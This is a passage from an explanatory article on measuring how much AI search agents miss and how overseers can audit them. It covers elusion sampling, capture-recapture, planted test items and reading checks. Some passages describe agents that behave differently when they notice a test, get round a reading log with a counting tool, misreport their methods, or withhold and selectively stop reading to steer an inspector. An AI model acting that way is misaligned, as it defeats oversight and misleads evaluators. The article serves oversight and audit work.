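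Stratifying improves the estimate much more than it lowers the upper confidence limit. In the incident archive, about seven in ten such audits would find no injuries in the 450 sampled reports without a search word, and so would estimate that the stratum has none. By the rule of three, it could still contain up to about 123. Adding the upper limits for both strata gives roughly 260 missed reports at 95% confidence, slightly worse than the 245 from a simple random sample of 600 with three finds. An auditor also can't save effort by skipping the unpromising stratum. Blair and Maron sampled only the subsets they expected to be rich in relevant documents, so their recall figures are upper limits.

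If more reading is possible, the overseer could have the agent open all 500 remaining matches before auditing the rest. The agent would then have found 240 injuries. If a sample of 600 from the other 18,500 reports contained none, at most about 92 would remain, and recall would be at least 72%. This takes 1,100 readings, 500 of which inform the overseer and also find 80 more injury reports for the company.

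### Stopping at the first good result

If an overseer keeps sending the agent back to search and auditing again until the result is good, the final audit is more likely than the others to have been lucky, because samples vary by chance. If 95 injury reports are missing and the overseer stops after any sample of 600 that contains none of them, a single sample has just under a 5% chance of passing. If the agent's further searches find nothing new, the chance that at least one of ten samples passes is nearly 40%.

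*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) shows that the same bias arises with a single sample if the overseer keeps checking it. The paper studies legal review in which software ranks documents and learns from people's judgements as they work. A common rule is to judge a random sample in advance, track the share of its relevant documents that the review has reached, and stop as soon as that share equals the target.

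Their proof uses a collection of N documents that are all relevant, a target recall of 50%, and a sample of n. The rule stops the review when it reaches the sample's (n/2)th document. On average, that document is number (n/2)(N + 1)/(n + 1) in the order of review, so the average recall is

½ × n/(n + 1) × (N + 1)/N

This is below one half whenever the sample is smaller than the collection. With a sample of ten from a large collection, it is about 45%. The shortfall shrinks as the sample grows, but even an unbiased rule set exactly to the target would miss it in many individual reviews.

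Lewis and colleagues correct both problems by fixing the stopping point in advance. The overseer draws a random sample from the whole collection, has someone identify the relevant items in it, and does not tell the searcher which they are. The search may stop only when it has found a set number of them. If recall is still only 80%, each hidden item has about an 80% chance of having turned up already, so the chance that all of 14 have done so is 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%. An overseer who waits for all 14 can therefore be 95% confident that recall has reached 80%. In general, for r hidden items and a target recall t, the required number j is the smallest for which

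Σ (r choose k) tᵏ (1 − t)^(r − k) ≥ 0.95, summing from k = 0 to j − 1

For a target of 80%, their rule gives these stopping points. The last column applies it to the incident archive:

| Relevant items in the sample | Naive rule stops after finding | Certified rule stops after finding | Incident reports to sample, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 12 | 14 | 1,100 |
| 30 | 24 | 28 | 2,300 |
| 50 | 40 | 45 | 3,900 |
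| 158 | 127 | 135 | 12,300 |

If there were 50 hidden injury reports, the agent would have found about 31 when it stopped, well short of 45. If it went on to open all 1,500 matches, it would find about 47 and could stop.

Small samples take little work to prepare but can make the search very long, because the agent has to find all or nearly all the hidden items. Lewis and colleagues repeated one test 100 times with different samples, and the longest review with 14 hidden items was 14 times as long as the longest with 30. A small sample is also sensitive to a single mistake. If the person preparing it marks a near miss as an injury, an agent that judges correctly will never report that item, so it can never stop under a rule that requires all 14.

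Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari add that an overseer cannot certify a search with the same judgements that helped to improve it. If an audit finds a missed report containing "he was taken to hospital", the agent should add the phrase to its regex. The new search will then do well on that sample because the sample was used to improve it, so the overseer needs a fresh one to test it. Alternatively, the overseer can plan a fixed number of audits and divide the permitted error among them. Five audits at 1% each keep the total at 5%, but ruling out 95 missed reports then requires a clean sample of about 900 each time instead of 590.

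### When readers make mistakes

All these calculations assume that the audit's reader is always right. Even a low rate of false alarms can badly distort an elusion test, because nearly every report in the sample is irrelevant and could be wrongly flagged. Suppose the reader of the 600 reports overlooks 20% of injuries and wrongly sees an injury in 1% of the other reports. On average, the reader will recognise 2.4 of the three real injuries and add about six false ones. The measured elusion rate is then 1.4% instead of 0.5%, the estimate of missed reports rises from 95 to 265, and estimated recall falls from 63% to 38%.

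If the overseer knows the error rates, a formula can undo them:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate)

Here that is (0.01395 − 0.01)/0.79 = 0.005, the correct elusion rate. However, the result depends heavily on the assumed false-alarm rate. If the overseer believes the rate is 0.5%, the formula gives 214 missed reports, and if 1.5%, it gives a negative number. A better remedy is to have a second person check the eight or nine reports that the reader flagged, which takes only minutes. This removes the false alarms but does not recover the injuries the reader overlooked, so the estimate would be 76 missed reports and a recall of 68%.

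Oard and Webber note that even an authoritative reader can be wrong, and that people often disagree about what is relevant. If one expert read an entire collection and a second expert judged the result, Grossman and Cormack would expect measured recall and precision of only about 65%. They also warn that nobody can put a limit on the error if readers know or can guess a document's earlier classification. A reader who knows that an agent passed over all 600 reports may expect to find nothing. The overseer can guard against this by mixing in some reports that the agent read, without saying which they are. If the reader is another copy of the agent's model, it may misunderstand the same reports that the agent did.

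Mistakes in the original search matter too, and an elusion test cannot detect them because it samples only what nobody read. An article by a consultant who advises plaintiffs' lawyers, ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, gives a hypothetical case with five million documents:

| | Reviewers marked relevant | Reviewers marked irrelevant | Unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
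| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

An elusion test uses only the last column and assumes the reviewers' judgements are correct, so its recall estimate is 250,000/330,000, or 76%. Sampling all three groups gives an estimate of 225,000/605,000, or 37%.

The numbers are invented, but a real case supports the same conclusion. In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave compared two reviews of 45,004 documents from a public archive about opioids. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that a generative AI tool found 88% of the relevant documents, while a team of 24 people using ranking software found 64%. ACEDS notes that the team's own elusion sample had indicated 100% recall. No relevant documents turned up among those the software had set aside, so the losses came from documents that people had read and wrongly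 rejected. Courts in two large US cases, concerning Uber and insulin prices, have refused to accept an elusion sample alone and required samples from all three groups.

For the incident archive, this would mean also sampling the 840 reports that the agent read and rejected. The overseer would find no mistakes among them in this example, because the agent judges every report correctly, but a real agent's rejections would be worth checking.

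Overall recall is the product of the recall at each stage. Grossman and Cormack give the example of a keyword search with 70% recall, ranking software with 80% and human review with 75%, which together find 42% of the relevant documents. In the incident archive, the regex matched 240 of the 255 injury reports (94%), and the agent opened 160 of those 240 (67%) and recognised all 160. Overall recall was therefore 63%, but an audit that tested only the regex would have reported 94%.

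### Exact counts and blind labels in a web corpus

An agent does not have to produce the statistics itself. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026) describes an audit that assigned exploring, counting and judging to different parties. The audit looked for systematic defects, such as spam or text in the wrong language, in the 26,470,482 documents that make up the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a collection of web text for training language models.

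An agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 explored the collection. It could count documents and compare their recorded properties without limit, but it could read only 300 documents per run. In three runs it chose to read 197, 180 and 173 documents, leaving at least a third of the limit unused each time. For each defect it reported, it had to write a rule that selects the affected documents, and a program then applied that rule to the whole collection. The largest defect was a content farm of machine-generated pages on two free web-hosting domains. Its rule matched 1,408,437 documents, or 5.32% of the collection.

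That count of documents matching the rule is exact, but some of them may be good. To find out how many, Šuppa and colleagues drew random documents from each rule's matches, leaving out those the agent had read, and mixed them with random documents from the whole collection. A native Slovak speaker judged 255 of them without knowing where each had come from. Of the 19 from the content farm, 14 were defective (74%, with a 95% interval from 51% to 88%). The farm therefore accounts for about a million defective documents, give or take roughly a quarter of a million.

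The labels supported six of the agent's seven findings, with defect rates of 53% to 100%, compared with 8% in the random documents. They did not support the seventh, a supposed network of machine-translated pages, where only one of 14 documents was defective. Without the blind check, that finding would have come with a count of 73,835 documents, as exact as those for the other six. The evidence is limited because only one person judged the documents and the researchers clarified what counted as junk partway through.

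Letting the agent choose its reading did not help it find more. Šuppa and colleagues also gave the same model 300 documents selected by fixed rules, with no tools. The best selection consisted of the documents with the lowest confidence scores for Slovak from the language-identification software. It led to four rules that the labels supported, while each agent run led to two or three and cost more than twice as much. Even a random sample of 300 documents would contain about 16 pages from the content farm. The agent mainly added exact counts and an explanation of why the original filters had missed each defect.

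The audit also exposed a gap in the reading log. Use of the document-counting tool was not logged as reading, but the agent could use it to return pieces of text. Claude Opus 5 did this three times in a separate run, so the official count of documents read in that run is too low. This did not happen in the three main runs, and later versions of the tool block such requests.

Šuppa and colleagues measured precision but state that the recall of their rules is unknown. Estimating it would require an elusion test on the documents that no rule matched. Their closest substitute is the random comparison group, in which two of 25 documents were defective. That result is consistent with a defect rate from about 2% to 25% across the collection, so the agent may have found most of the defective documents or only a small fraction.

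## Estimating what was missed from repeated runs and planted items

An elusion test can require someone to read a random sample of hundreds or thousands of items that the agent passed over. Auditors can avoid this reading by repeating the search and comparing the results, or by planting relevant items in the input and counting how many the agent finds. Both methods rely on an assumption about how the agent searches instead of a random sample, and the estimate can be badly wrong if that assumption is false.

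### Comparing two runs

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. This is capture-recapture, and it works for searches too. Suppose a second agent searches the incident archive and finds 150 injury reports. The first agent found 160, and 120 reports are on both lists. The second agent therefore found 75% of the reports on the first agent's list. If it also found 75% of all the injury reports, the total is

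160 × 150 / 120 = 200

The two lists contain 190 different reports, so the formula implies that both agents missed only ten. The true total is 255, and they missed 65.

The formula assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that a report on one list is no more likely than any other injury report to be on the second. Agents that use the same regex both miss the 15 reports without a search word, so those reports have no effect on the overlap. If both agents had opened matching reports at random, they would have had about 100 finds in common, and the estimate would have been 240, the number of injury reports that match the regex. They had 120 in common, perhaps because both favoured reports near the top of the list, and the larger overlap lowered the estimate further. If two agents opened the same 1,000 reports, they would produce identical lists, and the formula would give a recall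 of 100%.

The usual 95% confidence interval, about 192 to 208 here, does not reveal this because it allows for chance but not for dependence between the searches.

Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, show what the overlap can still establish. They assume only that a relevant item found by one agent is at least as likely as other relevant items to be found by another. The estimate then becomes a minimum:

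missed by both ≥ (found only by the first × found only by the second) / found by both

In the archive, that is 40 × 30 / 120 = 10 missed items, so the two agents' combined recall is at most 190/200, or 95%. Overlap cannot show that recall is high, because there may be any number of items that no agent can find.

Comparing what different reviewers found can show that recall is low. In Chang and Zhang's invented example, three AI reviewers pass 200 of 1,000 papers to human experts, who accept 120. Among the accepted papers that the third reviewer did not pass on, 30 were found only by the first reviewer, 30 only by the second, and six by both. The three reviewers together must have missed at least 30 × 30 / 6 = 150 acceptable papers, which puts recall at 44% or less.

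The assumption fails when agents specialise. If one agent searched only the clinic's folder and another searched everything else, they would find none of the same injuries, and the formula would give an infinite total even if together they had found all 255. Chang and Zhang recommend applying the bound only within a specialism.

An overseer should also do the arithmetic rather than leave it to the agent. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes an agent told to use capture-recapture to estimate the number of unique documents in several overlapping sources. The agent named the method in its report, but had scaled up from about thirty documents per source. It never used the document fingerprints it had downloaded, which would have revealed the overlap.

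### What a different search method adds

Using a different model for the second run doesn't guarantee that the runs are independent. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find bugs in 20 software projects and compared the results with 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers later fixed. They ran GPT-5.6 Luna ten times and compared nine of those runs with other models. The other models found 87% of the bugs that all nine runs had found, but only 5% of the bugs that none of the nine had found. Picking bugs at random within each type would have found 12–17% of each group.

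*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern in test answers. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to agree more often when both were wrong, so the problem may grow as models improve.

Changing the search method can help more. Qin and Xie (2026), in *Agent Retrieval Bench*, tested whether coding agents find the files they need, using 287 tasks for which those files were known. They compared an agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, with several static retrievers. A static retriever ranks all the files once for a given request and does not explore further. The agent succeeded if it touched at least one needed file, and the retriever if it placed one in its top 20. Converted from shares to numbers of tasks, the results were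 these:

| Static retriever | Both succeeded | Only the retriever | Only the agent | Neither | "Neither" as estimated from the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (embeddings) | 146 | 51 | 63 | 27 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B (embeddings) | 180 | 48 | 29 | 30 | 8 |
| RepoMap (project structure) | 170 | 36 | 39 | 42 | 8 |

The agent alone succeeded on 209 tasks, or 73%. Adding the top 20 files from Qwen3-4B would raise that to 260, or 91%.

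The last column shows the capture-recapture estimate calculated from the first three counts, next to the true value. The estimate is close with Qwen3-4B but misses most of the joint failures with the other two retrievers. Some tasks are hard for every method. On 22 of the 287, none of the static retrievers that Qin and Xie tested placed a needed file in its top 20. So although a different method finds more, its overlap with the agent can still give too low an estimate of what both missed.

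In the incident archive, an embedding search might find some of the 15 injury reports that contain no search word. If it found 150 injuries independently of the first agent, about 94 would be on both lists, and the formula would correctly give 255. But the lists could also overlap by 94 for other reasons, so the overseer could not tell from the lists alone that the estimate was right.

People may also notice what models miss. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compares nine sets of decisions about which research papers to include in a review. Seven of the 316 eligible papers appeared in only one set, and in each case people had made that set. The study could not count the eligible papers that everyone missed, because it determined eligibility only for papers that at least one of the original searches had put forward.

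### Finds that turn up only once

If repeated runs keep returning the same reports, another run will probably add little. If many reports have turned up only once, another run will probably find more. Good-Turing estimation, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, makes this exact:

chance that the next draw is new ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the number of draws so far and f₁ is the number of things drawn exactly once. To see why, set aside each draw in turn and ask whether the remaining draws include the same thing. They do not if it was drawn only once, so a share f₁/n of the draws would have been new.

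*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this method to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. An ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest wants to know how many species are still undiscovered. Böhme treats each input as an insect and each path through the program's code as a species.

In one example, Böhme used a fuzzer called AFL to test an image-processing library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once. The chance that the next input would reveal a new path was therefore about 447 / 63,600,000, or one in 142,000. After 24 hours it was about one in 1.3 million. AFL had found no crashes. Because a crash would have counted as a new species, these figures were also upper limits on the chance that the next input would cause one.

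A related formula, Chao1, estimates the number of species not yet found as roughly f₁² / (2f₂), where f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. After 12 hours, f₂ was 70, which gave about 1,430 undiscovered paths beyond the 4,944 already found. After a week, AFL had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total had fallen from about 6,370 to 5,408. The early estimate was good enough to show that AFL should continue, but it was nearly a thousand too high.

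Good-Turing estimates need many draws to be precise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with 95% confidence, the estimate is within about 16 percentage points of the truth after 1,000 independent draws and within about five after 10,000. These are worst-case bounds, and the error is usually smaller.

For search agents, it is natural to count each find in each run as one draw. The two runs over the incident archive produced 310 finds, and 70 reports turned up only once, so about 23% (70/310) of the finds in a third run would be new. Chang and Zhang prove a matching limit for interchangeable runs. The next run adds on average at most f₁/k new relevant items, where f₁ is the number of items found in exactly one run and k is the number of runs so far. For the archive, the limit is 70/2 = 35 reports, although 65 are still missing.

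The limit can help an overseer decide whether another run is worthwhile. *Mjolnir* (2026) describes a system of agents that looks for security flaws in firmware and chip designs. Five runs reported 25 distinct issues, 16 of which were each reported in only one run, so a sixth run should add no more than about three new issues.

The number of items found only once is easily inflated. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies Good-Turing to text from language models, notes that when two paraphrases are counted as different items, each appears to have been found only once. Two agents that describe the same bug in different words would cause the same error. False alarms also inflate the count because they tend to appear only once. When Paina and colleagues kept only the bugs that all ten runs of GPT-5.6 Luna had reported, the share that matched a maintainer's fix rose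 from about 7% to 10.5%.

### When the agent adapts its search

Good-Turing assumes that draws are independent and that the chance of drawing each item stays the same. A search agent breaks both assumptions within a single run because it uses what it has read to decide what to read next. It also has no reason to open the same report twice, so each report it finds is counted only once. The formula then gives a 100% chance that the next find will be new, even after the agent has found everything.

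The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose an agent working on the lawsuit Blair and Maron studied searches for "trap correction" until almost nothing new appears, so the estimated chance of a new find is close to zero. It then comes across the other name, "wire warp", and finds dozens more documents. The earlier estimate applied only to the search for "trap correction".

Researchers have studied this problem in adaptive fuzzers such as AFL, which keeps inputs that reach new code and alters them to make more. Böhme expected the resulting bias to shrink over time and found that the estimates performed reasonably well despite it. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz later found, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), that the standard estimators substantially understate the remaining risk. The fuzzer becomes more likely to find a particular error as it learns, while the estimate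 reflects its past performance. An engineer who relied on the estimate might stop a test that would have to run many times longer to reach the intended level of safety. The paper proposes new estimators to correct for this.

The question is still open. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage et al., 2026) sets out a plan to test one proposed remedy, which is to trust the estimates only when the number of things that have occurred exactly once equals the number that have occurred exactly twice.

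An overseer can avoid part of the problem by treating each complete run as one draw. The agent can adapt freely within a run, as long as every run starts fresh with the same instructions and no notes from earlier runs. Chang and Zhang's limit then applies, but only to further runs of the same kind.

The estimate covers only what such runs can reach. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical agent runs that searched for vulnerabilities in Pillow, an image-processing library. Each run reported 125 to 147 findings. The paper estimates that the search rules can reach 302 in total, and stresses that this is not an estimate of the library's true number of vulnerabilities. In the incident archive, repeated runs with the same regex would keep finding the same 240 injuries. Once every report found had turned up at least twice, the estimated chance of a new find would be zero, with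 15 injuries still missing.

### Planting items with known answers

An overseer can also measure recall directly by adding relevant items to the input and checking how many the agent finds. Suppose the overseer writes 40 injury reports, places them at random in a copy of the incident archive, and the agent finds 30. Estimated recall is 30/40, or 75%. The 95% Wilson confidence interval is about 60% to 86%. The agent also found 160 real injury reports, so the archive would contain about 213, with a range of roughly 186 to 267.

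Planting items is a form of capture-recapture in which the overseer's own items are the first catch. It assumes that planted items are as easy to find as real ones. If all 40 planted reports contained one of the agent's search words, the result would measure only the share of search matches the agent opened, which was two-thirds. In this archive the error would be small, because 94% of the real injury reports contain a search word. If only half did, true recall would be 33%, but the planted reports would still suggest about 67%, and planting more of them would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

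Tests of long-context models show that planted items can be easy to find. *The Pensieve Paradigm* (2026) describes a needle-in-a-haystack test of a model that manages its own context. The researchers removed the model's search tool because it would have let the model find the planted sentence almost every time, however long the text. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) uses a random string of characters as the planted item, because models may have seen the standard test during training. The random string prevents the model from answering from memory, but it is unlike anything in a real archive.

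Planted items can also leave out the kinds of report that the agent misses. An overseer who thinks of injuries as cuts and fractures will plant reports of cuts and fractures, and a language model asked to write the reports may use the same words that the agent would search for. Neither is likely to produce a report that hints at an injury only by saying "he went home early".

Planting too many items can change the behaviour being measured. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested models on code files with different numbers of known vulnerabilities. In C programs, Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the vulnerabilities when each file had one and 39% when each had nine. Newer models may do better, but an overseer should keep planted items about as sparse as real ones. This limits the precision of the estimate, because reducing the margin of error to five percentage points would take nearly 300 planted reports,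 more than the archive's 255 real ones.

An agent that recognises a planted item may conclude that it is being tested. It might then look for other items with the same odd features and find nearly all of them, while its recall for real injuries stays the same. Or it might search everything more carefully, which would make the recall estimate accurate for that run but too high for ordinary runs. The second possibility is realistic because Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less often in peralice's experiment when the task mentioned a benchmark.

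An overseer can check planted items before relying on them:

1. Give the agent each item on its own, with and without the relevant detail, much as Smyth and colleagues did with OverclaimBench's planted defects. It should flag only the version with the detail.
2. Mix the planted items with real ones and ask a person and a separate model to pick them out. If either does better than chance, rewrite the items that gave themselves away.
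3. Compare the planted items with real ones for length, date, location and the share that contain likely search words. The real ones must come from somewhere other than the agent's search, such as a random sample of the unread remainder.
4. Check that file names, creation dates and other stored details do not reveal which items are new.

A real item that the overseer already knows about is often better than an invented one. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a research survey, checked its literature search against the reference lists of the two closest existing surveys. It describes the result as recall relative to those lists, not to all relevant work. The company could similarly check how many of the injuries in its insurance claims the agent had found. Nobody would have to invent any wording, but insured injuries are probably more serious than average, and their reports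 may be easier to find.

### Asking about items the agent says it read

When there is no trustworthy reading log, an overseer can test an agent's claim to have read something by asking about items chosen at random. Suppose the agent claims to have read 1,000 incident reports but actually skipped 100. Asking about 29 random reports gives the overseer about a 95% chance of including at least one skipped report, because the chance of missing them all is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. The calculation is the same as for an elusion sample that contains nothing relevant. For the same chance, the overseer would need 59 questions if the agent skipped 5% of the reports, and 299 if it skipped 1%. These numbers hardly depend on how many reports the agent claims to have read.

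The same calculation applies to checking cloud storage. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese et al., 2007) describes a way for customers to check that a server still holds their files without downloading them. Before uploading a file, the customer divides it into blocks and computes a short tag for each. Later the customer names some blocks at random, and the server must return a short proof that it can compute only from those blocks and their tags. If the server has lost 1% of the blocks, a challenge covering 300 of them has a 95% chance of detecting the loss.

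The comparison with storage fails on timing. A storage customer cares only whether the server has the data when asked, but an overseer needs to know whether the agent read a report before being asked about it. An agent can open the report after hearing the question, answer correctly, and appear to have read it earlier, so the overseer should cut off its access to the files before asking.

A wrong answer does not prove that the agent skipped a report, because the report may have left its context window after the agent read it. The agent may also guess correctly about a report it skipped. If it does so half the time, as it might with yes-or-no questions, catching a 10% skip rate takes 59 questions instead of 29.

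It is better to have the agent write a short note on each report as it reads, before it knows which ones the overseer will check. The overseer then compares 29 randomly chosen notes with their reports. Each note should include something that requires understanding the report, such as what the worker was doing when the incident happened. If the notes only had to give the date or the last sentence, the agent could extract these from every file with a few lines of code, without reading the reports.

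## Whether selective reading can mislead an evaluator

Selective reading can also lead an evaluator to the wrong verdict. Suppose a safety inspector has to decide whether a company may keep using a packing machine. The company's agent searches the incident archive and tells the inspector in a brief, "The 40 reports cited here describe no serious injury." That is true, but the archive also holds a report, which the brief does not cite, that the machine crushed a worker's hand.

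The agent may have read that report and left it out. It may never have come across it, perhaps because a clerk identified the machine by serial number and the regex did not match. Or it may have seen the file name "Packing machine, hand injury" in a list of results and not opened the file because it expected the contents to count against the machine. Only the third case is strategic ignorance, which means avoiding information because of what it is likely to show. The sentence in the brief is the same in all three cases, and a check for overclaims would find nothing wrong with it.

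A reading log shows whether the agent read the report and left it out, but it is less useful for telling avoidance from an ordinary miss. If the file name appeared in no result, the agent cannot have avoided it. If the name did appear and the agent did not open the file, it may have avoided it, run out of budget, or thought it irrelevant. Li and Zhao's agents often passed over the paper they were looking for, though they had no reason to avoid it.

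### The argument and its weak points

The worry about evaluators rests on three premises:

1. The evaluator sees only what the agent selects.
2. The agent selects by cues that are linked to what the evidence shows.
3. The evaluator does not discount the evidence enough to allow for this.
4. The evaluator is therefore misled.

The first premise holds when an inspector receives only the brief, but not when the inspector can also read the log, sample the unread reports at random, or consult another source.

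An agent's choice of what to read nearly always depends on cues, because a search that ignored them would be useless. This does no harm unless the cues favour one answer. A search for "packing machine" can return reports with any verdict, but adding "passed inspection" favours reports that the machine passed. The bias need not come from the agent, since whoever orders a list of results can also skew what the agent reads.

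The third premise is the hardest to judge, and economists have studied it for decades. Their results also show that the conclusion does not strictly follow from the premises. An evaluator who discounts correctly may still make worse decisions because of the agent's selection, and one who discounts too little may make better ones.

### When silence counts against the sender

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that withholding evidence can fail to conceal anything. Suppose every company has a certificate that grades its machine from 1 to 5, which it can show or withhold but not forge. If the inspector assumes that a silent company has an average machine, grade 3, then companies with a 4 or a 5 will show their certificates. The silent companies now average 2, so those with a 3 do better by showing theirs. That lowers the average again, and those with a 2 do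 the same. Only companies with a 1 stay silent, so the inspector can infer their grade, a result economists call unravelling.

It works only if the inspector knows that the company has a certificate. In 1985, Ronald Dye analyzed the case where the company may not have one. Suppose machines are equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100, and one company in four has no score. Companies with scores above 33 then reveal them, and the rest stay silent. Half of the silent companies have no score, and their machines would average 50 if tested. The other half are hiding scores that average 17. The inspector therefore values a silent company's machine at 33, which is right on average but much too high for a machine that scored 5.

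If q is the chance that a company has no score, the cut-off is

100 × √q / (1 + √q)

so even a 1% chance of real ignorance lets companies hide scores below 9.

An agent that has read 5% of an archive nearly always has the excuse that it did not see a given report. If its brief does not mention a crushed hand, it probably never opened the report describing the injury. A trustworthy reading log removes this excuse for the reports the agent opened, so the inspector can treat silence about them as bad news, but it confirms the excuse for the rest.

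### Stopping at a favourable moment

An agent can also influence an evaluator without hiding anything. *A Theory of Influence* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2005), a working paper that led to *Influence through ignorance* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2007), models a "leader" who controls only when an inquiry ends. Everything the leader finds becomes public immediately, and a second person with different goals then makes the decision.

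Suppose the inspector initially thinks the machine is 50% likely to be safe and will approve it if that probability reaches 2/3. The agent's goal is to get the machine approved. It reads reports one at a time, shares each one, and stops when the inspector's probability reaches 2/3 or when the inspector is practically certain that the machine is dangerous.

The inspector updates correctly, so the average of the possible final beliefs must equal the starting belief. If q is the chance of reaching 2/3, then

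q × 2/3 + (1 − q) × 0 = 1/2

which gives q = 3/4. The inspector approves three machines in four, although only two in four are safe. Every safe machine passes, and so does half of the dangerous ones. If the agent always read to the end, no dangerous machine would pass.

The inspector in this example holds no false belief, since two thirds of the approved machines are safe, as the inspector thinks. The third premise is false here because there is nothing left to discount, yet the agent has changed the outcome. The inspector is misled if "misled" means being steered into decisions that a full reading would have prevented, but not if it means having a false belief.

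The example assumes a long supply of reports, each of which moves the inspector's belief only slightly. But an archive may not have that many reports, and a single report of a crushed hand may be enough to decide the question.

Brocas and Carrillo point out that declining to gather evidence, unlike withholding it, sends no signal, because a leader who stops gathering evidence knows no more than anyone else. An AI agent may differ from such a leader because it has seen file names and previews that the inspector has not, so its decision to leave a file closed can carry information. The inspector can recover some of that information by asking for the names of all the files that were listed but not opened.

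The agent loses much of its influence if the inspector can investigate independently. Suppose the burden of settling the question is a tenth of the harm done by approving a dangerous machine. The inspector should then investigate rather than approve at 2/3 confidence, because a one-in-three risk of that harm is worse than the burden of investigating. The agent would have to keep reading until the inspector was 90% sure the machine was safe, and the share of dangerous machines that pass would fall from 50% to 11%. According to a USC news release about the 2007 article, competing sources of information also weaken the effect, and in some circumstances remove it. Fixing in advance how many reports the agent must read would also take away its control over when to stop.

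### When selected evidence informs better than random evidence

An evaluator who knows that evidence was hand-picked may or may not learn less from it than from the same amount of random evidence, depending on how the data vary. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) proved this in *Strategic Sample Selection*.

Suppose the packing machine gets a reliability score each day, equal to a fixed level plus random noise. The level is two points higher for a safe machine than for a dangerous one. The inspector sees a single score and sets a pass mark that only 5% of dangerous machines would reach. The score may come from a random day, or the agent may look at ten days and submit the best score. In the second case, the inspector knows this and raises the pass mark to keep that rate at 5%. We want to know how many safe machines the inspector then turns away.

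| Type of noise | Spread of a random score (standard deviation) | Spread of the best of ten | Safe machines rejected, random score | Safe machines rejected, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.00 | 0.59 | 36% | 3% |
| Exponential | 1.00 | 1.24 | 63% | 68% |
| Gumbel | 1.28 | 1.28 | 68% | 68% |

With normal noise, extreme days are so rare that the best of ten scores is fairly predictable. The inspector can subtract the expected increase and is left with less noise than before. Exponential noise has a long upper tail, so the best of ten may come from one exceptionally good day, which makes it a less reliable measure of the machine than an ordinary score. With Gumbel noise, which statisticians use to describe extremes such as the worst flood of a year, choosing the best of ten only adds 2.3 points to every score. The inspector can subtract those points and is left with the same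 amount of noise as before.

In a working version of the article, Di Tillio and colleagues (2018) give the exact condition for a single observation. Let F(x) be the probability that the noise is at most x. Having more scores to choose from helps the evaluator when the curve log(−log F(x)) is concave (bends downward) and hurts when it is convex (bends upward). Gumbel noise is the boundary case, where the curve is a straight line. When the agent submits several observations, a stricter condition of the same kind guarantees the result.

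Seeing all ten scores is still better than seeing only the best one. The benefit of seeing the best score also depends on the inspector knowing that there were ten. An inspector who mistook the best score for a random one would keep the old pass mark, and the share of dangerous machines approved would rise from 5% to 40%, whatever the type of noise. The 2018 version, however, describes cases in which even an unaware evaluator gains, mainly when the evaluator was strongly inclined to reject and was turning away too many good candidates.

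To judge an agent's brief, an evaluator needs to know how many reports the agent looked through before choosing the ones it cites. That number is in a reading log but often missing from the brief.

### Whether people discount enough

In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, Degan, Li and Xie (2019) tested the adjustment in a laboratory, using a simpler model that Di Tillio and colleagues had published in 2017. Each of two bins holds 50 balls, which are either all red or all blue, with equal chances. A project is worth one point for every red ball, and the evaluator must give up a fixed sum to approve it. A "researcher", who gains only if the evaluator approves, chooses one bin to show.

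In the first half of each session, the researcher chose which bin to show without seeing either colour. A red bin then meant that the project was worth 75 points on average, and a blue one meant 25. In the second half, the researcher first saw the colour of one bin. The obvious strategy is to show that bin if it is red and the other if it is blue. A blue bin then means that both are blue and the project is worthless. A red bin is weaker evidence than before, because three of the four equally likely combinations lead to one, and they are worth 100, 50 and 50 points, an average of 67.

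Two situations show whether the evaluator has allowed for this. A red bin at a cost of 70, or a blue bin at a cost of 10, justifies approval only if the researcher chose blind. Degan and colleagues ran the game with 18 pairs of people, and with 18 more evaluators who faced a program that always followed the obvious strategy.

| What the evaluator saw | Researcher | Approved after a blind choice (theory: 100%) | Approved after an informed choice (theory: 0%) |
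|---|---|---|---|
| Red bin, cost 70 | person | 51.0% | 46.1% |
| Red bin, cost 70 | program | 65.4% | 46.3% |
| Blue bin, cost 10 | person | 60.0% | 43.1% |
| Blue bin, cost 10 | program | 87.5% | 37.3% |

Evaluators moved in the right direction but not nearly far enough, and with human researchers the changes were too small to rule out chance. The blue-bin result with human researchers is weaker evidence than it looks, because those researchers followed the obvious strategy only 83.9% of the time. By the study's formula, that makes a project behind a blue bin worth about 12 points, so approving it for 10 was a reasonable bet. With the program, which never deviated from the strategy, evaluators still approved a worthless project in more than a third of blue-bin decisions.

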